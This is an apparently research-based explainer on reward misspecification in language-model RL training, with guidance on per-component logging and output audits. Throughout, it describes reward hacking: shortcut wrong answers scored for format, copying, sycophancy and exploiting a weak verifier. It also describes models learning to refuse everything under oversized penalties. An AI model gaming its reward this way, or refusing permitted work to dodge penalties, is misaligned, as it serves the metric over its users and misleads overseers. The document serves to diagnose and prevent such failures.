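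The test also needs a standard for what a designer would endorse. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use the model before optimisation, which they call the base policy, as their standard. They define reward hacking as optimising the written reward and leaving the true reward (the score that would capture everything the designer wants) lower than it was under the base policy, so a mediocre result that still improves on the base policy does not count.

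### Wrong weights, wrong measures and wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, divide faulty rewards into three types. Their own examples come from simulations of traffic, epidemics and blood-sugar control and from a video game, but each type has a counterpart in language-model training:

- **Misweighting:** the written reward covers the same considerations as the true one but gives them the wrong relative importance. An example is a penalty of 10 for errors that do only as much harm as a right answer does good.
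- **Ontological misspecification:** the written reward uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average vehicle speed in place of commuting time. For a language model, the ratings meant to measure a summary's quality may mostly measure something else, such as how easily a rater can check it.
- **Scope misspecification:** the written reward measures the right thing, but only in part of the domain where it matters. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe rewards that check a final answer and ignore the steps leading to it. If the designer wants every step to be sound, a lucky guess with invented reasoning can still earn full marks.

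The summary example comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019). Models trained on 60,000 human judgements of summaries learned mostly to copy. They copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising online posts and 98% of the time when summarising news articles. Labellers still preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people in 96% of comparisons for posts and 84% for articles.

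Copying is an easy way to stay accurate, and labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Ziegler and colleagues think this does not explain why labellers preferred copied text to the human summaries. They suspect some labellers checked mainly for copying because it was quick.

The types overlap. Pan and colleagues classify an epidemic-policy reward that ignored political cost as ontological misspecification, but leaving out a consideration is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the example could also count as misweighting.

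They trained agents on nine faulty rewards, and five of these lowered the true reward: three of the four ontological errors, the single scope error and only one of the four misweightings. Nine cases are too few to show that misweighting is the milder fault. One misweighting they list as harmless, in the video game, also lowered the true reward when they trained the agent for longer.

### When a higher reward can mean a worse model

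The endorsement test looks only at the best policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any increase in the written reward could lower the true one. They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected rewards under the two reward functions. In other words, the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

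This can happen even if both rewards rank individual outputs in the same order. Suppose a right answer, a refusal and a wrong answer have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and written rewards of 1, 0 and −10. For the 80% model, answering everything then scores higher than refusing everything on the true reward but lower on the written one.

Wang, Tian and colleagues define misspecification as a failure to preserve the true preference ordering. That ordering has to cover policies as well as single outputs, because otherwise an oversized penalty would not count as misspecified.

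Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. Almost every written reward is therefore hackable in this sense, so the definition cannot be used to separate good training recipes from bad ones. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice.

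It is more informative for a small set of policies. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and the written reward gives 1 point per room. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, switching from one combination to another never raises the written reward while lowering the true one. If the third room is really worth 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two but earns half as many points. Equal weights on correctness, format and length cause the same problem if a correct answer is worth more than good format and brevity together.

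### A penalty that makes refusal the best policy

A penalty that far exceeds the actual harm of an error clearly fails the endorsement test if the best policy the model can learn under it is to refuse everything, because the designer wanted useful answers.

Such a reward can look almost perfect before training. Suppose the 80% model at first refuses only 0.1% of questions. Over its outputs, the written reward, which penalizes an error by 10, has a correlation above 0.999 with the true reward, which penalizes an error by 1. Both are high for right answers and low for wrong ones, and refusals are too rare to affect the correlation much. Training then makes refusals the usual output, so the designer can no longer judge the written reward by the earlier correlation.

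Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a written reward must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimisation breaks that correlation.

### A good optimum that training does not reach

The mathematics experiment by Yuan and colleagues is harder to classify. Its reward gives one point each for accuracy, format and length, and an output that satisfies all three, [1,1,1], scores highest. Any designer would endorse a model that always produced such outputs, so the reward passes the test, assuming the model can learn to produce them. The model trained with GRPO instead gave short, well-formatted wrong answers.

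One can call these optimisation failures, because the reward ranks the right policy highest but the algorithm did not find it. If every disappointing run counted as misspecification, the term would also cover badly chosen learning rates and too little exploration. Developers might then rewrite a sound reward when they should have changed the training.

Some of the results support this view. Yuan and colleagues also tested a scheme that raises the weight of components that have recently improved. It gave 51.2% accuracy and a mean of 80.7 across the three scores, compared with 37.5% and 75.4 for fixed equal weights. The run with fixed weights therefore did not find a policy that the same model could learn and that scores higher even on the equal-weight reward.

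With the same equal weights, GDPO almost matched GRPO's mean score but kept far more accuracy. Since the two models' scores under the written reward barely differed in these single runs, the choice of algorithm largely determined which model training produced. PPO's higher accuracy is weaker evidence that the reward was sound, because PPO changed the model little and so had less chance to reduce its accuracy.

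The argument for a wider notion of misspecification is that a reward not only ranks finished policies but also supplies the signal the model learns from during training. A reward that ranks an excellent policy highest is of little use if its signal leads the model to a different policy.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give part of this argument a mathematical form. They distinguish a reward model's accuracy, the share of output pairs that it ranks correctly, from its reward variance, which measures how far apart it scores the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

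(average reward variance at the start of training)^(−1/3)

A reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones has a variance of 0.25 if the model is right half the time and about 0.001 if it is right once in a thousand attempts. With everything else equal, the lower bound on training time is about 6.3 times as high in the second case.

A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still train a policy extremely slowly. A less accurate one can do better if it gives more distinct rewards to the outputs the policy is likely to produce. The best reward model also depends on the starting model, because different models produce different outputs. Razin and colleagues proved these results for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output, but their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

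The theorem only partly supports the wider notion of misspecification, because it concerns slow learning, whereas the mathematics model learned quickly in the wrong direction. It fits the shortcut lock-in described earlier, because the variance of the accuracy score across all outputs fell from about 0.19 to 0.08 between steps 35 and 40.

The dispute narrows if we consider only policies the model could learn. Given the 3,000-token limit, it probably could not have learned to produce [1,1,1] every time. The most accurate model that Yuan and colleagues trained, using their own method of changing the weights, reached 60.7% accuracy but had a mean score of only 66.8. The model with a mean score of 80.7 was less accurate than the untrained model, whose accuracy was 55.9%.

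The equal weights were a misweighting if the designer cared mainly about right answers, but a designer who cared equally about accuracy, format and length would accept that ranking. GRPO then made the result worse than the weights alone would have.

### A reversed sign

Sometimes a reward is designed well but implemented incorrectly. Ziegler and colleagues describe a case from 2019, when they were using human ratings to train a language model to continue texts with positive sentiment. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

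That would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The account is brief, and it makes most sense if the KL penalty was part of the reward that the bug reversed:

| Version | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| Intended | rating − β × KL |
| Whole reward reversed | −rating + β × KL |
| KL sign reversed as well | −rating − β × KL |

In the middle version, the model earns more reward by drifting away from natural language. In the last version, the KL penalty works normally again, so the model writes fluent text with the lowest ratings it can get.

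The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. The model quickly learned to write only such continuations, even when the opening text was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only once it had finished.

The reward in the code fails the endorsement test as badly as a reward can, but the reward the researchers designed may well have passed. The incident therefore counts as a misspecification in the code rather than in the design. Laidlaw and colleagues say that optimising the exact negative of the true reward is arguably not reward hacking, because nobody would have considered the negative a reasonable stand-in. The model also didn't need to find a loophole, since the code directly rewarded the worst outputs.

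### What no choice of weights can do

A weighted sum also has a limit that better weights cannot remove. Suppose a model can give three kinds of response, with scores for helpfulness and safety of (1,0), (0,1) and (0.4,0.4). The designer prefers the balanced response because one that is useless or unsafe has no value. With non-negative weights w₁ and w₂, at least one of them above zero, the totals are

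w₁, w₂ and 0.4(w₁ + w₂)

The larger weight is always at least half of w₁ + w₂, so one of the lopsided responses always beats the balanced one. If the balanced response scored (0.6, 0.6), it would win whenever each weight made up between 40% and 60% of their sum.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains the limit geometrically. With two components, each profile is a point on a plane, and the weights set the angle of a straight line. The profile with the highest weighted sum is the last point the line touches as it slides outwards. A point in a dent between two others is never the last, so no choice of weights gives it the highest weighted sum. *ParetoHqD* (2025) adds that if the best available trade-offs form an inward curve, only the two ends can have the highest weighted sum.

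The limit weakens if the model may choose responses at random. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that a random mixture of policies has the average of their values, weighted by the probability of choosing each policy. Giving each lopsided response half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.4, 0.4) on both components. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that, once random policies are allowed, mixing policies that are each best for some weighted sum can produce the best trade-offs for any measure that rises with each component's average.

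But users receive individual responses, not averages, and every response in that mixture is either useless or unsafe. A designer who judges each response by its weaker score would give the balanced response 0.4 and the two lopsided ones 0. No weighted sum of the scores ranks the balanced response above both of the others. Equal weights do not favour the even mixture either, because the two lopsided responses and every mixture of them have the same total.

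This is a way to test whether a composite reward fails because of its form and not its weights. Yuan and colleagues and Verma both make some version of this claim.

The three-response example proves that a fault of form can exist, but the mathematics experiment is not a clear case of one. In that experiment, [1,1,1] has the highest total under any positive weights. Among the models that Yuan and colleagues trained, the most accurate gets a higher total than the one with a mean of 80.7 if accuracy weighs more than about 5.4 times as much as each of the other two components. The highest ratio they tried with fixed weights was 2. Nobody knows whether training at 5.4 would have produced such an accurate model, so the experiment does not show whether a fixed sum was bound to fail.

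An oversized penalty is a simpler case. Reducing the penalty from 10 to 1 makes answering the better choice for the 80% model, so the form of the reward was adequate and only the size of the penalty was wrong.

### When the reward is right and the learned aim is wrong

A model can also behave badly after training on a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that remain capable in new situations but pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

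In their main example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that did so. The researchers then replaced the expert with one that took a wrong order. The agent followed it just as skilfully and repeatedly received negative rewards. The reward had been correct throughout, but the agent had learned to follow its partner. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as a failure of capability.

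Developers can tell goal misgeneralisation from misspecification by applying the written reward to the bad behaviour. Suppose they train a résumé screener on examples in which every suitable applicant has a degree, and it later rejects suitable applicants who have none. If the reward would penalise those rejections, the reward is right and the screener has learned the wrong rule, which is goal misgeneralisation. If the reward would give the rejections a high score, it is misspecified.

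The R-Tuning experiment described earlier resembles goal misgeneralisation, although it used supervised training. The model learned to decline questions it had never answered correctly, but it also declined problems it had previously been able to solve from a different set.

Wang, Tian and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the "synonymous or closely related" terms for reward hacking. Treating the two as the same could lead developers to choose the wrong remedy. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. After training on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, it kept collecting shields even when the monsters had gone. Training on 100-step episodes solved the problem without any change to the reward.

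*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur in the same model. An excessive penalty could teach a screener to reject most applicants, and the screener could also learn a false rule about degrees. Correcting the penalty would leave the false rule in place.

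## How do checks on each reward component reveal the problem?

A developer can find some faults in a composite reward before training by running the reward code on a few outputs written by hand. Other faults appear only once the model starts to change, and these are easy to miss in a log of the total reward. Logging each component separately, called component-wise tracking, gives the developer a better chance of noticing them in time.

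### Scoring outputs that ignore the task

A constant policy gives the same kind of output for every prompt. Policies worth testing include always rejecting, always refusing, writing nothing and giving a wrong answer in perfect format. The developer scores each one on a sample of training prompts and compares its average score with that of honest attempts, such as the starting model's own outputs. If the constant policy scores higher, training may drift towards it.

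The test should use the actual reward code, because a correct formula can be implemented incorrectly. Scoring one cheerful and one explicit text before training would probably have exposed the reversed sign in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment.

Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, describe their reward in enough detail for such a check. They trained two small Qwen models on grade-school maths problems. A right answer earns 4 out of a maximum total reward of 7.5, a wrong number within 10% of the right answer earns 1.5, and a missing or unreadable answer loses 0.5. The paper does not state what any other wrong number earns, but 0 is the only remaining value. The other three components reward the layout tags, the presence of the answer tags and the number of calculation steps.

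| Output | Correctness | Layout | Answer tags | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, perfect layout, more than four steps | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| Within 10%, otherwise the same | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Right, no tags or marked steps | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Wrong number, perfect layout, more than four steps | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| No readable answer, otherwise the same | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
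| Empty output | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

A nearly correct answer in perfect layout earns more than a correct answer in plain text, and even a completely wrong number earns 85% as much.

An attempt in perfect layout that is right with probability p averages 3.5 + 4p, so it always scores higher than a deliberately wrong answer in the same layout, which gets 3.5. Without tags or marked steps, the attempt averages 0.1 + 4p, which exceeds 3.5 only if p is above 0.85. At the fifth training step, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rollouts averaged 2.98, so wrong answers in perfect layout would have outscored them.

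The model did not adopt the constant policy. It solved 64.8% of the test problems at step 30 and 68.6% at step 180. A model that solves problems at this rate with perfect layout earns an average reward of about 6.1, far more than the constant policy. A constant policy that beats the starting model is therefore only a warning, and the developer should also compare its reward with what the model could plausibly learn to earn.

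### Finding the point of indifference

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight sanity checks that apply to any learning algorithm. One tests whether the reward function ranks two outcomes in the same order as people do. For self-driving cars, they compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine published reward functions they could evaluate scored the crash higher.

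A second check measures how strongly a reward function favours one outcome over another. It needs a bad outcome A, a safe outcome B and a good outcome C. The indifference point is the probability p at which the safe outcome is worth exactly as much as a gamble between the other two:

score(B) = p × score(C) + (1 − p) × score(A)

Suppose a parked car scores 0, a completed trip 10 and a crash −90. Driving then scores the same on average as staying parked when the probability of completing a trip, p, is 90/100 = 0.9, or one crash for every nine completed trips. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 95 km.

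All nine published functions accepted more frequent crashes than Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk drivers aged 16–17. Even the strictest accepted about 2,000 times as many. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

For a language model that can answer or refuse, A is a wrong answer, B a refusal and C a right answer. The indifference point is then the threshold c/(b + c) from the earlier discussion of refusals. The method also works for trade-offs that have nothing to do with refusing. In Chawla and colleagues' reward, let B be a right answer in plain text, and let C and A be a right and a wrong answer in perfect layout:

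p = (4.1 − 3.5) / (7.5 − 3.5) = 0.15

A model that always answers correctly in plain text earns the same reward as one that formats every answer perfectly but is right 15% of the time. The designer has to decide whether that is acceptable. It might be if a program discards every answer without tags, but a student reading the solutions would probably not think so.

One objection to Knox and colleagues' test is that a collision penalty that reflects the real harm could teach a poor driver never to move, just as a heavy penalty for errors can teach a model to refuse. Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward should not depend on how good the current policy is. The designer can start from a better policy, or begin with a smaller penalty and raise it to its proper value during training.

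### Changing one thing in an output

To test whether the reward encourages a particular fault, Knox and colleagues suggest taking an output that has the fault, changing as little as possible to remove it, and scoring both versions. If the faulty version scores higher, the reward probably contains a loophole.

Chawla and colleagues' reward fails this test for padding. A correct, perfectly formatted answer earns 6.9 with two calculation steps and 7.5 with five, so adding three pointless steps to a two-step solution raises its score. The training logs show no sign that the models exploited this. The larger model's outputs shortened from about 243 tokens at training step 5 to 171 at step 180.

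The step count illustrates another of the eight checks. Knox and colleagues advise designers to reward outcomes and to be wary of rewarding a method that usually leads to them. They judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed rewarded methods, such as staying near the centre of the lane. It is often easy to think of situations in which following such a rule is bad driving.

Checks on each component also reveal redundancy. In the maths reward, a complete pair of answer tags earns 0.5 as part of the layout and another 1.0 for being present. The tags alone therefore earn 1.5, as much as a number within 10% of the right answer, although neither component gives them a large reward by itself.

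### What to log during training

The first statistics to record for each component during training are its mean, its standard deviation and the share of rollouts where it is nonzero. The mean alone can be misleading because a penalty of 10 on 1% of outputs and a penalty of 0.1 on every output both average −0.1. The rare penalty has a standard deviation of about 1 and can dominate the groups where it occurs, while the constant penalty has a standard deviation of zero and cancels out of every advantage.

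The standard deviation should be measured within groups as well as across the batch. Suppose a batch has two groups of eight answers, one all correct and the other all wrong. The standard deviation is 0.5 across the batch but zero within each group, so the model learns nothing about correctness from either group.

Logging the share of groups in which all rewards are equal is therefore also useful. According to verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, a guide to training diffusion models (which generate images and other media), a share that stays above 0.5 is a sign of saturated rewards or badly chosen task difficulty. A fall in the average spread of rewards within groups usually gives an earlier warning.

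With a composite reward, the share of groups with unequal rewards and the average spread within groups should both be calculated separately for each component. Small differences in length can keep the total reward unequal in nearly every group, even when correctness no longer varies in most of them. The average spread can also fall for a harmless reason, such as the model having learned the format.

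Correlations between components, again within groups, show whether the components compete. If correctness and brevity have a strong negative correlation, the model will tend to gain one and lose some of the other. Two components with a correlation near +1 act almost as one component with their combined weight.

### Splitting the advantage

Because the total is a weighted sum, a GRPO advantage is a sum too. Each component contributes

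weight × (component score − its group mean) / standard deviation of the total

The earlier group of eight maths rollouts shows how informative this is. With equal weights, the advantages split as follows (rounding causes differences of 0.01):

| Rollouts | From accuracy | From format | From length | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 long attempt, right | +0.88 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +1.39 |
| 2 long attempts, unfinished | −0.13 | −0.76 | −0.76 | −1.64 |
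| 5 quick guesses, wrong | −0.13 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.38 |

Accuracy counts against each guess, but format and length together outweigh it four to one. Format and length have identical values in this group, so they act as one component with twice the weight.

A component's share of the advantages in a group is its weight times its covariance with the total, divided by the variance of the total. The shares add up to 1. Here accuracy has 17%, and format and length have 41% each, although all three have equal weight. A share can be negative if the component conflicts with the others.

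### Counting whole profiles

The mean score for each reward component does not show which scores occur together. Suppose accuracy and format both average 0.5. Half the outputs may be correct and well formatted while the other half fail both checks. Or half may be correct but badly formatted, and the other half well formatted but incorrect. The means are the same, but in the second case the model never gives a usable answer.

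With three components that are each 0 or 1, there are only eight possible profiles, so a developer can log how often each one occurs. Yuan and colleagues track the one they consider a shortcut, a wrong answer with full marks for format and length. Their shortcut ratio is

number of rollouts with profile [0,1,1] / number of all rollouts

The component means from their maths experiment put rough limits on this ratio. At step 35, format and length together averaged 1.187, so at most 59% of rollouts can have had full marks for both. At step 40, they averaged 1.883. Assuming that few outputs received partial scores for length, at most about 12% of rollouts can have missed full marks on either component. Another 9% had the right answer, so at least 79% must have had the shortcut profile.

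The ratio detects only the shortcut that the developer has thought of, so logging all the profiles is safer. Continuous scores need cut-offs first. For answers with citations, for example, the developer could count outputs that score below 0.2 on correctness and above 0.8 on citations.

### What training libraries record

Several libraries log at least some of these figures automatically. TRL, a widely used library from Hugging Face, is one of the more thorough. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, TRL records the mean and standard deviation of each reward function, the weighted total, the share of samples in groups where every output got the same reward, output lengths and the share of outputs cut off at the length limit. It logs the KL divergence only when the KL penalty is on, and the penalty is off by default.

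TRL logs a separate reward for each reward function, so if a developer computes correctness, format and length inside one function and returns the sum, the log will contain only that sum. The documented metrics also don't include correlations, shares of the advantage or profile counts, so the developer has to add them.

Logs based on verl, another training library, can be less detailed. AgentScope's *trinity.trainer.verl.utils module* describes a function adapted from verl that records the mean, maximum and minimum of whole-output scores, rewards and advantages, but doesn't split them by component. The same project's *Monitor Metrics Reference* gives separate averages for accuracy and format as examples. PSRL's *RLVR*, a guide to another training framework, lists task correctness, the final training reward and accuracy on validation problems as three separate curves, so users could at least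 see if the reward rose while correctness fell.

Metrics with the same name can also measure different things. TRL computes `reward_std` across the full batch, while Swift, another fine-tuning library, computes it within each group and then averages over groups. For the two groups above, one all correct and one all wrong, TRL's method gives 0.5 and Swift's gives 0.

### From a curve to a likely cause

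The following patterns suggest where to look first. None of them proves its cause, which is why the last column gives a further check.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Total rises, correctness falls | Gains in easier components outweigh the loss | Split the advantage by component |
| A penalty shrinks towards zero and correctness falls | The model avoids the fault by not attempting the task | Count refusals and identical verdicts |
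| Format and length scores jump, outputs become much shorter | Quick guesses are replacing reasoning | Calculate the shortcut ratio |
| Rewards are equal in most groups | The model gives constant outputs, or it solves everything | Look at the mean of correctness |
| The total varies within groups but correctness does not | Other components alone are steering the update | Count groups with equal correctness |
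| Format scores fall, more outputs are cut off | Outputs are running into the length limit | Compare finished and unfinished outputs |
| One component approaches its maximum and its spread disappears | The model has learned it, or its rule is too easy to satisfy | Score deliberately bad outputs on it |

Chawla and colleagues' smaller model shows why the total reward should be broken down by component even in a successful run. Between steps 30 and 150, the mean reward rose from 3.77 to 6.13, while test accuracy rose from 64.8% to 67.0%. If training accuracy rose as much as test accuracy, the correctness component gained only about 0.09, and most of the 2.36 increase must have come from layout, tags and steps, or from near misses.

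That estimate is rough because each reward figure comes from a single training step with a few prompts. At step 180 the mean reward was 7.21, which is possible only if at least 88% of that step's answers were right, far above the test accuracy of 68.6%. Separate curves for the four components would have made the estimate unnecessary.

### A total close to zero

The résumé screener of Jain and colleagues is harder to interpret, because many different combinations of component scores give the same total as its final mean training reward of −0.033. Jain and colleagues still take the reward's levelling-off as a sign that the model's evaluations had moved closer to what they wanted.

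Suppose the model was as accurate in training as in the test, where it accepted 85% of suitable applicants and no unsuitable ones. Half the training examples were suitable applicants, so the status component would average about 0.70. With its weight of 0.40, it would add 0.28 to the total. The other three components must then have contributed −0.313. Their weights add up to 0.60, so they would have averaged about −0.52 on a scale from −1 to +1, which means the model was doing badly on them even though its verdicts were mostly right.

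GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, so a negative total is not a fault in itself. For example, the skills component depends on how many skills match, but the model outputs only a score and a verdict. If the component measures the applicant's skills, all rollouts for one applicant get the same value. The component would then lower the total without affecting training, and we could detect this by checking whether its standard deviation within each group is zero.

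The reported output lengths suggest another cause. Outputs averaged 60–90 tokens overall, but those that ended normally averaged only 30–50, so some must have reached the length limit. Jain and colleagues also report a "clipped ratio" of 0.1 to 0.2, which they describe as the share of policy changes. In TRL, `clipped_ratio` is the share of outputs cut off at the limit. If they were using that metric, 10–20% of the outputs were incomplete and probably lost points as invalid.

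They also cite a 97.3% fall in the training loss as evidence that the reward was useful. This is weak evidence, because the GRPO loss can rise, fall or oscillate in a healthy run (von Csefalvay, *The post-training instrument cluster*).

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

Separate curves for each component still do not show which features of an output that component favours. OpenAI faced this problem in 2026, when its models kept mentioning goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company traced the habit to a single reward signal.

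After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the search. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

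Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. A new analysis found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt asked for playful language. This setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so goblins were mentioned about 78 times as often per response with the setting as without it.

The prompt explained some of this, but the increase from one model to the next suggested that training was amplifying the habit. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not, and looked at how the reward signals scored each kind. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

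OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that produces 76.2% is 21, with higher scores in 16 of them. If the datasets were independent, a neutral signal would produce higher scores in 16 or more of the 21 about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though it is more plausible if OpenAI checked many signals and reported the most extreme one.

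The comparison also does not show which feature the signal favoured. An output that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in general than another output for the same task. Replacing only the creature word and scoring the output again, as in the test by Knox and colleagues, would show whether the signal favoured the word itself or the playfulness.

The model also mentioned goblins without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with it. The company tracked these mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

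Reusing outputs could strengthen this effect. Some highly rewarded outputs contained creature words, so these words became more common in later rollouts. When developers used such rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, the model learned the words again without the reward. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

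OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction telling Codex not to mention these or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

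There is good evidence that the reward signal contributed to the habit. But OpenAI does not report training the same model with and without that signal, so it is uncertain how much of the habit came from the signal and how much from the reused outputs.

### When no component measures the fault

The goblin investigation worked because one recorded signal favoured the unwanted words and the investigators knew which words to look for. A fault that no component measures does not show up in the recorded signals. Knox and colleagues point out that a reward function neither rewards nor penalises outcomes it leaves out. If a car is rewarded for progress but not for its passengers' comfort, it may learn to accelerate and brake harshly while every logged component improves.

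A component can also measure its target badly. Yuan and colleagues caution that better-balanced weights do not make the rewards themselves valid, and that a reward model's factual errors or preference for long answers can still shape the policy. In their experiment with open-ended requests, one reward model gave all three scores. If that model preferred long answers, all three scores could rise together as the outputs grew longer, and the component logs would not show a problem.

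OpenAI first noticed the goblins, too, through users' complaints and one researcher's conversations with the model. No evaluation score had dropped, and no training metric had spiked.

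## What should an audit of the model's outputs look for?

An output audit means systematically reading and measuring sampled outputs. It should look for faults that the training reward misses, so it must judge them by at least one standard outside the reward.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small experiment that trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The program that set the reward checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint earned the same reward as solving the task. During GRPO training, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. The researchers discovered this by checking all the digits, and no breakdown of the reward could have revealed it.

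When a language model supplies the reward, a different judge can provide the outside standard. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to turn LinkedIn members' profiles into short job-search queries. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the queries during training. For the main evaluation, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with one extra criterion:

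| Model | Training judge | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.282 | 0.595 |
| GRPO | 0.374 | 0.559 |
| GRPO with a rule against copying the profile | 0.548 | 0.706 |

Plain GRPO raised the training judge's score but lowered the independent judge's by 0.036, just over the 0.03 difference that the researchers treat as a tie. With the rule against copying, both scores rose, but the training judge's rose 2.4 times as much.

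If both scales run from −1 to 1, part of that factor may arise because the independent judge's score started closer to the maximum and had less room to rise. The two gains would then cover 37% and 27% of the distance from their starting scores to the maximum. The judges also differ in model family and criteria, and the researchers did not separate the effects of these two differences.

### Which outputs to sample and how to read them

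The audit needs a fixed set of prompts that the model never sees in training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used 1,000 counselling conversations and 971 story prompts for this purpose. The reference model and several checkpoints should all answer these prompts. Without the reference model's outputs, an auditor cannot tell whether training caused a fault or the model had it from the start.

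Checking only the final model can also be misleading. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write stories using a single criterion, such as plot coherence, for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined.

All the models in an audit must generate their outputs with the same settings, because the settings can change which model scores higher. Verma describes a 14-billion-parameter model that beat its untrained version by 16.7 points when it always chose the most probable token, but was 23.6 points behind with its thinking mode switched on.

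The auditor should read three groups of outputs separately:

- **The highest-scoring outputs** show what the reward encourages, including any loopholes.
- **The lowest-scoring outputs** show what it discourages, which may include good answers in the wrong format.
- **A random sample** shows how common each fault is.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs contain stray symbols, and 15 of these are among the 50 with the highest scores. The fault affects 30% of the top group but 2% of all outputs. An auditor who reads the top group will find the fault quickly, but needs a random sample to get a fair estimate of its rate across all outputs.

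Some prompts earn high scores whatever the model writes, so it helps to compare outputs for the same prompt, as OpenAI did when it investigated the goblins. Baldo and colleagues had a language model look for suspicious patterns in 32 rollouts at a time, each labelled as scoring above or below the average for its prompt.

Auditors should read the outputs in random order, without knowing which checkpoint produced each one or what reward it earned. They should note anything odd before turning to a checklist. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts, and later committed to letting such doubts block a release even when A/B tests look good.

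### Measurements and the faults they expose

| Measurement | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| Share of each verdict, compared with the true share | A constant or lopsided verdict |
| False rejections and false acceptances, counted separately | Too much caution or too much leniency |
| Refusal rate on harmless prompts | Refusing to avoid penalties |
| Distribution of output lengths | Almost empty answers, padding, copying |
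| Repeated phrases and n-grams (runs of n words) within an output | Loops and filler |
| Variety across outputs | Stock openings, the same theme for every prompt |
| Tone or sentiment | Flattery, blanket pessimism |
| Agreement with an independent scorer | Loopholes in the training reward |

The distribution of lengths matters more than the average. If half the outputs have 10 tokens and half have 390, the average is 200, which looks normal. Sometimes the average is enough to reveal a problem. Liu and colleagues at LinkedIn also trained a model with simpler criteria that did not penalise copying. Its queries averaged 105.9 characters, compared with 14–18 for the other models, because it copied text from the profiles.

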